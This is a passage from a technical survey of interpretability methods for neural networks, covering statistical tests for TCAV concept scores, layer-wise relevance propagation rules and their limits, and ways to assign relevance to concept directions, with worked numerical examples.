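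In place of the salmon, the paper uses a network with random weights. It cites studies in which heatmaps, probes and several other methods gave plausible explanations for such networks. In the paper's own demonstration, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 film reviews. Some summaries of its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

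A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations. Probes are a harder case, because they can do much better than guessing without doing better than they would on an untrained network. The paper proposes to randomise the network's weights B times, repeat the whole analysis on each version, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. On this test, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they didn't significantly beat those on the untrained versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random layers.

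These experiments use probes, but the paper lists CAVs among the explanations the test could cover. It also argues that CAVs have a deeper problem, because activations alone do not determine which concepts produced them. To apply the test to TCAV, a researcher would re-initialise the image network many times, estimate a new CAV for "striped" in each version from the same pictures, and compute the TCAV score for the same output unit. In an untrained network, the "zebra" unit is unrelated to zebras, so its scores should be as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. The score's distance from 0.5, in either direction, is therefore a suitable quantity to compare.

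A t-test against 0.5 within one network is no substitute. Simple visual properties can be readable from untrained layers, as they were in Alain and Bengio's digit network, so an untrained network's CAV may be stable across runs. If its gradients are also similar across pictures, the network can give almost the same extreme score in all 500 runs.

Other null models test other explanations. Re-initialising only some layers tests whether those layers matter, and using a partly trained network tests whether the effect appeared late in training. Shuffling the labels between the concept pictures and the random ones is a version of the random-concept test. A score that passes all these tests could still come from something that accompanies the concept, such as the road in pictures of cars.

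### Early results and a recent medical use

Kim and colleagues applied the test to two image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception v3, using concepts that were not among the networks' classes. Some results were expected, such as "red" being important for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others suggested bias, such as "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron" and the class "ping-pong ball" being sensitive to one racial group. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough to rank "arms" above the other concepts they tried, which was consistent with earlier computer-generated images of dumbbells that included an arm.

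Many of these scores came from relative CAVs, which separate one concept from related ones instead of from random pictures. For example, the relative CAV for "striped" separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. A high score then means the logit rises when the activation becomes more striped as opposed to dotted or meshed. This is a narrower result than sensitivity to stripes in general.

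They also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as it should be, but also relatively high for a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. This fits the network's frequent misgrading of grade 1 cases as grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to have the network give that type of aneurysm less weight at grade 1.

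These results made the method popular, but most of them only check it against what people already believed. Agreement is encouraging, though a network could recognize zebras without using stripes. Kim and colleagues' captioned pictures allowed a stricter check.

The test is still used in much the same form. In *ExECG*, Jang and Jo (2026) present a software framework for explaining networks that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from 10-second recordings with 12 channels, and tested four concepts at several layers. "Atrial fibrillation" scored high at every layer, with 95% confidence intervals well above 0.5. "Sinus rhythm", the normal rhythm, scored lower, while "abnormal T-wave" and "bradycardia" (a slow heartbeat) stayed close to 0.5.

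In a second network, which estimates blood potassium, only "abnormal T-wave" had scores significantly above 0.5, while the other three concepts stayed near 0.5. This result is more informative because doctors know that potassium changes the shape of the T-wave, and the network was trained to predict potassium levels, not to describe the wave. In the first network, the highest-scoring concept was the condition the network had learned to detect. A high score for that concept reveals little about which features of the recording the network uses, although a low score would have been alarming.

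Jang and Jo used a separate method for that, without CAVs. A generator altered a recording until the network's probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The altered version had weaker P-waves and irregular gaps between beats, both typical of the condition. Jang and Jo use 0.5 as the chance level for their CAV results, so the objection about random concepts applies to those results too.

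### Why more data may not settle a score

Averaging over more random pictures makes a CAV more stable, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the TCAV score often stays variable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain why with a simple model. Let μ be the sensitivity that a perfectly estimated CAV would give for one picture. The sensitivity from an actual CAV, estimated from N examples, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability that the picture counts as positive is then

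P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives this probability for σ = 1.

| Examples | μ = 0 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

A few hundred examples nearly always give the right sign when the true sensitivity is 0.1. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, more examples bring the estimate of S closer to zero, but the count uses only its sign, which remains equally likely to be positive or negative. The variance of the picture's contribution to the count, p(1 − p), therefore stays at 0.25, the largest variance possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

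Using more zebra pictures doesn't make the TCAV score stable, because they all share one CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that when pictures have directional derivatives near zero, the signs of those derivatives are correlated, and that this correlation does not fade as the CAV improves. If 30% of the pictures have derivatives close to zero and similar gradients, their signs flip together, and the TCAV score changes by 0.3.

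The usual remedy is to divide the examples into s batches, compute a CAV and a TCAV score from each, and average the scores. In the model, this divides the variance by s, but it also makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average towards 0.5. With μ = 0.1 and 400 examples, the expected score in the table is 0.98 for one batch, 0.84 for four batches of 100, and 0.69 for sixteen batches of 25.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing vote with a gradual one, Φ(αS). A picture with a strongly positive S contributes almost 1, one with a strongly negative S almost 0, and one with S near zero about one half. The parameter α sets how steeply the vote changes with S. A very large α reproduces the ordinary count, and an α close to zero gives every picture a vote of about one half.

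For a whole class, they first divide each picture's S by its standard error τ, which measures how much S would vary if the CAV were estimated again from new examples. When the CAV is a difference of means, τ is simple to calculate:

τ² = var₊(g·a)/n₊ + var₋(g·a)/n₋.

Here g is the gradient for the given picture, and the two variances are those of g·a among the concept pictures and among the others. The score is the average of Φ(κS/τ) over the class, where κ controls the steepness.

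They recommend two values of κ. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior reason to expect either sign. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score matches the average over s batches, but the researcher needs only one CAV. A picture whose S is half a standard error above zero adds 1 to the ordinary count, but only 0.69 with κ = 1 and 0.60 with κ = 1/2, the value that matches five batches.

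In the model, when the true sensitivity is zero, the batch-matching version has 33% less variance than averaging over two batches, and the reduction approaches 36% as the number of batches grows. With five batches, the variance is 0.032 for batch matching and 0.05 for averaging, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary count and 0.083 for κ = 1.

None of these four values falls as N grows. The smoothed vote becomes steeper as the standard error shrinks, so when the effect is exactly zero, smoothing reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. Keeping α fixed would make the score settle at one half, but the vote would no longer be a probability. The smoothed score also doesn't measure importance, because a tiny sensitivity many standard errors above zero still counts as almost 1.

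Schnoor, Said and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 re-estimated CAVs for each setting. The batch-matching version had the lowest variance of the four methods at all three sample sizes, and the ordinary count had the highest. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the benefit is that scores are more repeatable.

The experiment also showed that smoothing cannot remove the influence of species on a CAV. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV estimated from all the birds together partly represents species. The researchers built a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. Against this reference, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly with more examples, because less random noise obscured the difference between the pooled and within-species directions.

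They therefore advise using all the examples for one CAV, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting them. The two recommendations apply to different scores. Splitting helps with the ordinary count, but a single CAV does at least as well with the smoothed vote if the model holds and the estimate of τ is accurate.

### When the rest of the network is linear

At one layer of many networks, the TCAV score cannot be anything but 0 or 1 for a single CAV. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove this for the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, when the remaining step is linear. The logit is then

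h(a) = w·a + b,

where w is the list of weights for the class and b is a constant. The slope of the logit with respect to each unit is that unit's weight, so g = w for every picture. It follows that

S = v·w,

which doesn't depend on the picture at all. Either every picture in the class has a positive sensitivity, or none does. With w = (4, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.6 for every zebra, and also for every horse and every cucumber.

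ResNet50, Inception v3 and DenseNet121 all end with a layer that averages each pattern's grid into one number, followed by a single linear layer. The result holds for the gradient of the logit, but not for the gradient of the training loss.

At this layer, an average TCAV score of 0.7 over 30 runs means that 21 of the 30 CAVs had a positive dot product with w. The average reflects only variation between CAVs, not the share of zebra pictures that are sensitive to the concept, which the TCAV score is supposed to measure.

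Aslam and colleagues use the result to save time. Since S is a single dot product, the researcher doesn't need to run any of the class's pictures through the network. On a dataset of faces, they measured a 13% to 32% reduction in total running time. They propose using the penultimate layer's score in place of the scores at the few layers before it, which works only if the scores are similar across those layers.

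They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. If the penultimate layer's score is 0 or 1 and the earlier layer's score is an uninformative 0.5, the agreement is 0.5. Lower agreement means that the two scores tend to fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Their experiments used 28 concepts and 50 combinations of concept and class. The table shows some of the results for CAVs computed as a difference of means, at five layers before the penultimate one.

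| Network and pictures | Nearest layer | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50, skin lesions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet animals | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet animals | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| DenseNet121, faces | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

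Aslam and colleagues conclude that agreement is mostly above 0.75 up to four layers back. This fairly describes the results as a whole, but there are serious exceptions. The ImageNet test used the standard TCAV example, the concept "stripes" with animals such as zebras and tigers. Four layers back in ResNet50, more than half of the scores had reversed. In DenseNet121, the scores for faces disagreed almost completely at the layer right next to the penultimate one, but agreed at the layer before that.

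CAVs from an SVM agreed better for ResNet50 on ImageNet, with 0.93 at the second layer and 0.54 at the fourth. Aslam and colleagues therefore recommend the SVM for complex datasets and the difference of means elsewhere. But agreement between layers is a weak reason to choose a method, because two layers can give the same wrong answer.

For example, their face classifier had learned to tell blond hair from other hair, and the difference of means gave "necktie" a score of 1 for the class "not blond" at all five layers they tested in each of three networks. They take this as a sign that the CAV is correct, since 99.35% of the blond people in the dataset wear no necktie. However, people who wear neckties are mostly men, so the CAV may partly represent "male". The score would then be just as consistent across layers and networks if the classifier used features of men's faces and ignored neckties.

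Comparing scores with those of untrained networks is also less informative at the penultimate layer. In an untrained network with the same design, the score for a single CAV is again exactly 0 or 1, with about equal probability, because the random output weights have no preferred sign. About half of all untrained networks would therefore match a trained network's score of 1. A useful comparison at this layer has to test whether the size of the sensitivity, measured for example by the cosine similarity between v and w, is larger in the trained network than in the untrained ones.

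## How relevance propagation divides an output among units

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a popular way to compute the shares that a relevance test uses. LRP starts with the logit and works backwards one layer at a time, splitting each unit's share among the units that feed it. Most people use LRP to make heatmaps of pixels, but the backward pass also produces a relevance for every unit, which concept tests use.

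### The basic rule

During a forward pass, unit i has activation aᵢ and sends zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. Unit j adds its inputs and a constant bias bⱼ to get zⱼ. It then applies a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

The basic rule gives each lower unit the same fraction of unit j's relevance as it supplied of zⱼ:

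Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

Take a layer with activation a = (1, 2), followed by two hidden units and an output:

u₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) = 3

u₂ = ReLU(3a₁ − a₂) = 1

output = u₁ − 2u₂ = 3 − 2 = 1.

The output's relevance is its own value, 1. Hidden unit u₁ contributed 3 to that value and u₂ contributed −2, so those are their relevances. Hidden unit u₁ received 1 from a₁ and 2 from a₂, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2. Hidden unit u₂ received 3 from a₁ and −2 from a₂, which add up to 1, so its relevance of −2 splits into 3 × (−2) = −6 for a₁ and −2 × (−2) = 4 for a₂. Adding the parts gives a₁ a relevance of 1 − 6 = −5 and a₂ a relevance of 2 + 4 = 6.

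The relevances add up to 1 at every layer. This property is conservation:

output = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by this kind of constraint rather than by a particular formula. They point out that conservation alone doesn't guarantee a unique or meaningful answer. Their counterexample splits an output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Here, that would give u₁ a relevance of 0.6 and u₂ 0.4. The total is still 1, but u₂ now appears to have raised an output that it lowered.

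Biases weaken conservation because a bias's share of the relevance has no lower unit to go to. The lower units receive Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) in total. If a unit's value of 4 comes from contributions of 1 and 2 and a bias of 1, a quarter of its relevance is lost. With a bias of −1, the unit's value is 2, and the lower units receive one and a half times its relevance. One can spread the difference evenly over the lower units, but this adjustment doesn't reflect what they contributed.

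### Why there are other rules

The relevances given by the basic rule can change abruptly when the input hardly changes. Suppose a₂ is 2.99 instead of 2. Then u₂ is only 0.01 and the output is 3.97, but a₁ still has a relevance of −5. If a₂ rises to 3.01, u₂ switches off, the output becomes 4.01, and the relevance of a₁ jumps to 1. A deep network has many units close to switching on or off. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore advise against using the basic rule except for simple functions, such as the last few layers.

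The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ.

This shrinks the relevance that passes through units whose inputs nearly cancel. With ε = 1 at the lower layer, the jump described above almost disappears, because the barely active u₂ now passes a relevance of only about −0.06 to a₁, instead of −6. However, ε also absorbs some relevance, as a bias does.

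The gamma rule keeps the total but favours positive weights. With w⁺ standing for a weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] Rⱼ.

Setting γ to 0 gives back the basic rule. As γ grows, the formula approaches the positive-only rule, also written z⁺, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ.

The positive-only rule is also a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives them weights α and β. The positive-only rule sets α = 1 and β = 0.

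The table applies each rule to the lower layer of the example, keeping the relevances of 3 and −2 for the hidden units.

| Rule at the lower layer | Relevance of a₁ | Relevance of a₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −2.25 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Positive-only | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Three different divisions of the output satisfy conservation exactly. The epsilon total is above 1 because ε lowered the relevance of u₁ by 0.75 but raised the relevance of u₂, which is negative, by 1.

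The rules differ in their reference point, the activation with which each one compares the actual activation. Samek and colleagues derive this from deep Taylor decomposition, which treats each unit as a small function to explain on its own. While a ReLU unit is active, its value is linear in its inputs, so when the inputs change from a reference point ã to a, the unit's value changes by exactly Σᵢ (aᵢ − ãᵢ)wᵢⱼ, and each term is one input's share of that change.

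For u₂ = 3a₁ − a₂, the basic rule uses the reference point (0, 0), and the gamma rule with γ = 1 uses (0.5, 1.5). The positive-only rule uses (2/3, 2), which lowers a₁ until u₂ reaches zero but leaves a₂ unchanged. Because u₂ is 0 at all three points, these rules account for its full value. The epsilon rule with ε = 1 uses (0.5, 1), where u₂ is still 0.5, so it accounts for only half of that value.

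These numbers need not match the effect of removing an input. Setting a₁ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2, an effect of −1, while setting a₂ to 0 lowers it to −5, an effect of 6. The positive-only rule matches the effect for a₁, and the basic rule matches the effect for a₂. No conserving rule can match both, because the effects add up to 5 and the output is 1.

In practice, people mix the rules. Samek and colleagues use epsilon for the fully connected layers near the output and a gamma or alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below. The best choice also depends on the evaluation method. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) found that epsilon did better when they deleted or inserted parts of a layer, but they cite other evaluations, based on where objects are in the picture, that favour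 rules such as the positive-only one.

### Whether LRP is a gradient method

In the example, the output changes at a rate of 1 − 2 × 3 = −5 as a₁ increases and 1 + 2 = 3 as a₂ increases, so the gradient is (−5, 3). Multiplying each slope by its activation gives (−5 × 1, 3 × 2) = (−5, 6), the same result as the basic rule.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the epsilon rule, with ε small enough to neglect, always gives a relevance score equal to the input multiplied by a modified gradient. An ordinary gradient multiplies the weights along each path by the slope f′(z) of every nonlinear function on that path. The modified gradient replaces each slope with the ratio f(z)/z.

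The proof goes backwards through the layers. Suppose that unit j's relevance is its activation f(zⱼ) times some multiplier mⱼ. This is true at the output, where the multiplier is 1. The basic rule then sends unit i

(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · f(zⱼ)mⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · [f(zⱼ)/zⱼ] · mⱼ.

This is again an activation times a multiplier, so the same form holds one layer down.

For ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Basic LRP therefore equals gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, if the biases keep their share of the relevance. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that this still holds if the network also uses max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values.

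The slope and the ratio differ for other nonlinear functions. The function tanh flattens out for large inputs, so at z = 2 its slope is only 0.07, while the ratio is 0.48. LRP passes back almost seven times as much there because the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. The difference is even larger for the sigmoid function near z = 0, where the function equals 0.5. At z = 0.01 its slope is 0.25 but its ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful results with sigmoid units.

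In a ReLU network, LRP with the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, but LRP with the gamma or positive-only rule is not a gradient method, even though software may compute it in much the same way. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), for example, runs LRP on forecasting models as an ordinary backward pass with altered local slopes, which are no longer the network's actual slopes. Dividing the positive-only relevances in the example by the activations gives (−1, 1), but the output does not change at those rates when a₁ or a₂ changes slightly. Bach and colleagues instead distinguished LRP from derivatives because its rules still work for functions that have no derivative.

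### Positive-only rules can lose the class

The positive-only rule gives cleaner heatmaps, but Sixt and colleagues showed that these heatmaps can stop depending on the class being explained. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevances by a table of non-negative shares. Multiplying many such tables together tends to give the same pattern whatever the starting relevances.

Suppose each layer has two units and, at every layer, the rule splits the first unit's relevance 70/30 and the second unit's 40/60. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit and another with all of it on the second. After one layer, their relevances are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After two, they are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). Each layer shrinks the gap between the two classes to 30% of its size, so after five layers it is about 0.002, and both classes have relevances close to (0.57, 0.43).

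Negative shares can prevent this. In the hand-worked network, moving one point of relevance from u₁ to u₂ changes each input's relevance by 2.67 under the basic rule, but only by 0.67 under the positive-only rule.

Sixt and colleagues tested the effect on 200 photographs with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. In one photograph, the positive-only heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Across the photographs, the maps for the correct class and a random class had a similarity close to 1 under the affected rules, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Replacing the later layers' weights with random numbers also barely changed the affected rules' maps. The usual alpha-beta setting that includes negative contributions, α = 2 and β = 1, had the same weakness. The basic rule did not have it because of its link to the gradient.

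One response is to use the basic rule for the final fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule below them. Sixt and colleagues found that this only partly worked. In VGG-16, the class then affected how bright each region of the map was, but not which details stood out within it. The problem remained in ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that positive-only maps can still reliably mark pixels that affect the output when covered, even though the maps are insensitive to randomising the weights. That is a fair defence of using the maps to locate important pixels, but it doesn't help to test whether stripes count towards "zebra" rather than "horse".

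The loss builds up with every layer the relevance passes through, so concept scores for units close to the output are affected less than pixel maps, especially if the layers above those units use the basic or epsilon rule.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

An LRP heatmap adds together everything that contributed to an output. Achtibat and colleagues developed Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) to pull the parts of the heatmap apart. They choose one or more units in a hidden layer, set the relevance of all the other units in that layer to zero, and then continue the backward pass:

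Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ if unit j is among those chosen, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, keeping only u₁ gives the inputs relevances of (1, 2), which add up to 3. Keeping only u₂ gives (−6, 4), which add up to −2. Adding the two pairs gives (−5, 6), the relevances with both units kept.

In a convolutional network, the natural choice is a channel, the whole grid of units for one pattern. Summing relevance over the grid measures how much that pattern contributed to the output, and the conditional heatmap shows where in the picture the contribution came from. Conditions can also cover several layers at once, to trace, for example, how a channel for "animal on branch" depends on channels for wood and feathers in lower layers.

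These concepts are the network's own channels, not user-defined CAVs. To learn what a channel stands for, the user looks at the pictures in which it was most relevant to a class. Achtibat and colleagues prefer these to the pictures that activate the channel most strongly, because a channel can be very active without affecting the output. For the northern flicker whose heatmap highlighted the eye and the red stripe, they used CRP to find channels that they named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The dotted texture of the plumage was the most relevant.

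The researchers chose the names by interpreting the pictures, and the method assumes for simplicity that each channel represents one concept. If "female" is spread over forty channels that also represent other concepts, no single channel will isolate it. Testing such a concept requires assigning relevance to an arbitrary direction in activation space.

Channel relevances can still help find errors. Heydari and colleagues applied them to a network that detects cars in drone footage of floods. They grouped the training detections by their pattern of channel relevances and compared new detections with the typical pattern of the nearest group. One false detection, of a window on a roof, relied unusually heavily on a channel for the side windows of white vehicles.

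### Attention, normalisation and word order

The rules above apply to units that add up their inputs, but transformers, the networks behind most language models, also multiply computed quantities together. Their attention layers update the vector for each token (a word or part of one) with a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. The network computes both the weights and the vectors.

If an attention weight of 2 multiplied a value of 3, the result would be 6 (real weights are at most 1, but whole numbers are easier to follow). Gradient times input would credit each factor with the full 6, for a total of 12. One solution is to treat the weight as a constant and give all 6 to the value. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each factor 3, so that some relevance also flows back through the computation of the weights.

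That computation includes softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Three scores of 0 become three weights of one third, so the output is nonzero even when all the inputs are zero. AttnLRP uses gradient times input at this step, even though this does not conserve relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the lost relevance to the share that a bias absorbs.

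Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling every entry doesn't change the result. Scaling the activation therefore has no effect on anything computed from that result. The rate of change in that direction is Σᵢ aᵢgᵢ, the sum of gradient times input, so this sum is always zero, however large the output. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. The standard fix is to treat the divisor as a constant, which makes the layer linear.

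With these repairs, Arras and colleagues show that both the constant-weight version of LRP and AttnLRP can run as a single modified gradient pass. They also suggest checking the software by setting all the biases to zero and seeing whether the relevances add up to the logit. In AttnLRP, the softmax step does not preserve the total relevance even then.

Relevance can also be lost at the input. Many transformers encode token order by adding a position vector to each token's vector. If an entry of 3 consists of 2 from the word and 1 from its position, the basic rule assigns a third of its relevance to the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier methods ignored this share, which violates conservation. They track the relevance of position separately. Newer models often encode position by rotating vectors inside every attention layer, and for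 these models their method assigns relevance to the rotations in each layer. However, their final score for each token adds up only the positive parts, so the scores no longer divide the output exactly, even though the underlying rules were designed to.

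## Assigning relevance to a concept direction

A CAV usually combines hundreds or thousands of units, so a researcher needs a way to decide how much of each unit's relevance to assign to the concept's direction.

The problem doesn't arise when each concept has its own unit. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human-defined concepts, then classifies the picture from that list alone. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) applied LRP to four such models, trained on photographs of 200 kinds of bird with 112 concepts. When one model recognised a Baltimore oriole, 38 concepts contributed. The largest shares were 6.0% for white upperparts, 5.8% for yellow as the main colour and 5.4% for a multi-coloured tail. In two of the models, concepts that the model had predicted to be absent often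 received positive relevance, and Furby and colleagues leave the reason open.

Most networks have no such list, so the concept has to be a direction. No paper appears to define a method called a "relevance-based CAV", and researchers sometimes use "relevance" for the gradient test too. Wenkmann and Garreau, for example, describe TCAV as evaluating a concept's relevance, although TCAV compares the CAV only with the gradient. "Relevance-based CAV" could mean measuring the relevance of an existing CAV, searching for directions with high relevance, or dividing the whole activation among several concepts so that their relevances add up to the output. A researcher can also take the dot product of a CAV with the list of unit relevances, but the result is not a share of the output.

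### Giving the concept its own axis

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) inserts a "virtual layer" into the network. This layer rotates the activation so that one of the new axes lies along the concept, then rotates it back. The network's output stays the same, but between the two rotations there is a unit for the concept, which LRP can score like any other unit.

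Suppose a layer has two units and the logit is 2a₁ − a₂, so the gradient is g = (2, −1). The CAV is v = (0.8, −0.6), and the direction perpendicular to it is u = (0.6, 0.8). For a picture with activation (1, 3), the logit is −1 and the two units have relevances of 2 and −3.

This activation lies −1 along v and 3 along u. Rotating back gives −1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 1 for the first unit and −1 × (−0.6) + 3 × 0.8 = 3 for the second. The basic LRP rule splits each unit's relevance in proportion to these terms:

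- The first unit's activation of 1 consists of −0.8 from v and 1.8 from u, so its relevance of 2 splits into −1.6 and 3.6.
- The second unit's activation of 3 consists of 0.6 from v and 2.4 from u, so its relevance of −3 splits into −0.6 and −2.4.

The concept direction v therefore has a relevance of −2.2, and u has 1.2. Chormai and colleagues show that the whole calculation reduces to one formula for the concept relevance:

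R = (v·a)(v·c).

Here c is the context vector, which lists each unit's relevance divided by its activation, cᵢ = Rᵢ/aᵢ. In the example, c is (2/1, −3/3) = (2, −1), the same as the gradient, so the formula becomes (v·a)(v·g). The table shows the formula's value for two pictures.

| Activation | Direction | Activation along it | Gradient along it | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | v | −1 | 2.2 | −2.2 |
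| (1, 3) | u | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| (3, 1) | v | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.96 |
| (3, 1) | u | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.04 |

The relevances for each picture add up to its logit, which is −1 for the first picture and 5 for the second. The concept sensitivity v·g is 2.2 for both pictures because the gradient is the same. The concept relevance changes from −2.2 to 3.96 because the activation along v changes.

The relevances add up because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. For any full set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1,

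Σₖ (vₖ·a)(vₖ·c) = a·c = Σᵢ Rᵢ.

The right-hand side is the total relevance of the layer, which equals the logit if LRP lost no relevance to biases between the output and this layer. A user with one CAV in a layer of 512 units doesn't have to specify the other 511 directions, because their combined relevance is a·c − R. The CAV needs to have length 1, because doubling its length would quadruple R.

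If the CAV points along a single unit, the formula gives that unit's ordinary relevance, so the channel scores that Achtibat and colleagues use are a special case. In convolutional networks, Chormai and colleagues give a direction one weight per channel and apply the formula at each position in the grid.

### Where the context vector comes from

Each attribution method has its own context vector. Gradient times input uses the gradient, while integrated gradients uses the average gradient along a straight line from a reference point to the actual activation. *Decompose the model* (2024) generalises integrated gradients to trace how concepts in one layer affect concepts in another.

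Two methods can assign the same relevance to every unit but different relevance to a concept. Suppose the activation in the example is (2, 0). Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule both give the units relevances of 4 and 0. But Chormai and colleagues set the LRP context vector to 0 for inactive units, so it is (2, 0), while the gradient is still (2, −1). The concept's relevance is then 2.56 with LRP and 3.52 with the gradient, and the relevance of u is 1.44 and 0.48, respectively.

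The gap comes from the second unit, whose activation of 0 is the sum of −0.96 from v and 0.96 from u. Gradient times input assigns relevance to both terms even though they cancel, while LRP assigns them none. This can affect many units at once, because many may be zero for any given picture after a ReLU.

The choice of LRP rule can reverse the sign of a concept's relevance. In the earlier network with two hidden units and activation (1, 2), the context vector was (−5, 3) under the basic rule and (−1, 1) under the positive-only rule. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a relevance of −1.32 with the first vector and 0.44 with the second, although both rules conserve the total relevance. A concept's relevance is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the rule.

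### Searching for directions with high relevance

A user's CAV may describe something the network hardly uses. Chormai and colleagues also developed two ways to find directions that matter to the output, without any concept pictures. Both methods need activations and context vectors for many pictures of a class. Most of their experiments used 500 pictures and 20 grid positions from each, which gives 10,000 pairs of vectors.

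Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the direction with the highest average relevance:

maximise the average of (v·a)(v·c), where v has length 1.

The solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix E[acᵀ + caᵀ], where E is the average over the pairs. Further eigenvectors give further directions. Replacing c with a turns the method into ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) without centring, which finds the direction along which the activations are largest. PRCA also accounts for how the output responds.

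PRCA can give a direction that partly points towards features that don't affect the logit. In the earlier example of the zebra on grass, the activation is (1, 1) for stripes and green background and the gradient is (4, 0), so the stripe unit accounts for the whole logit of 4. For this picture, PRCA gives the direction (0.92, 0.38), which is tilted towards the background. Its relevance is 1.31 × 3.70 = 4.83, more than the entire logit, and the perpendicular direction gets −0.83. The tilt raises the relevance because the background adds to v·a. It would disappear over many pictures if the background unit averaged zero and varied independently of the context vector, but a unit after a ReLU is never negative.

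For a single picture, the highest relevance any direction can have is

(a·c + |a||c|) / 2,

where |a| and |c| are the lengths of the vectors. With a = (1, 3) and c = (2, −1), this is 3.04, even though the logit is −1. A high relevance for a direction chosen in this way is therefore partly a result of the search.

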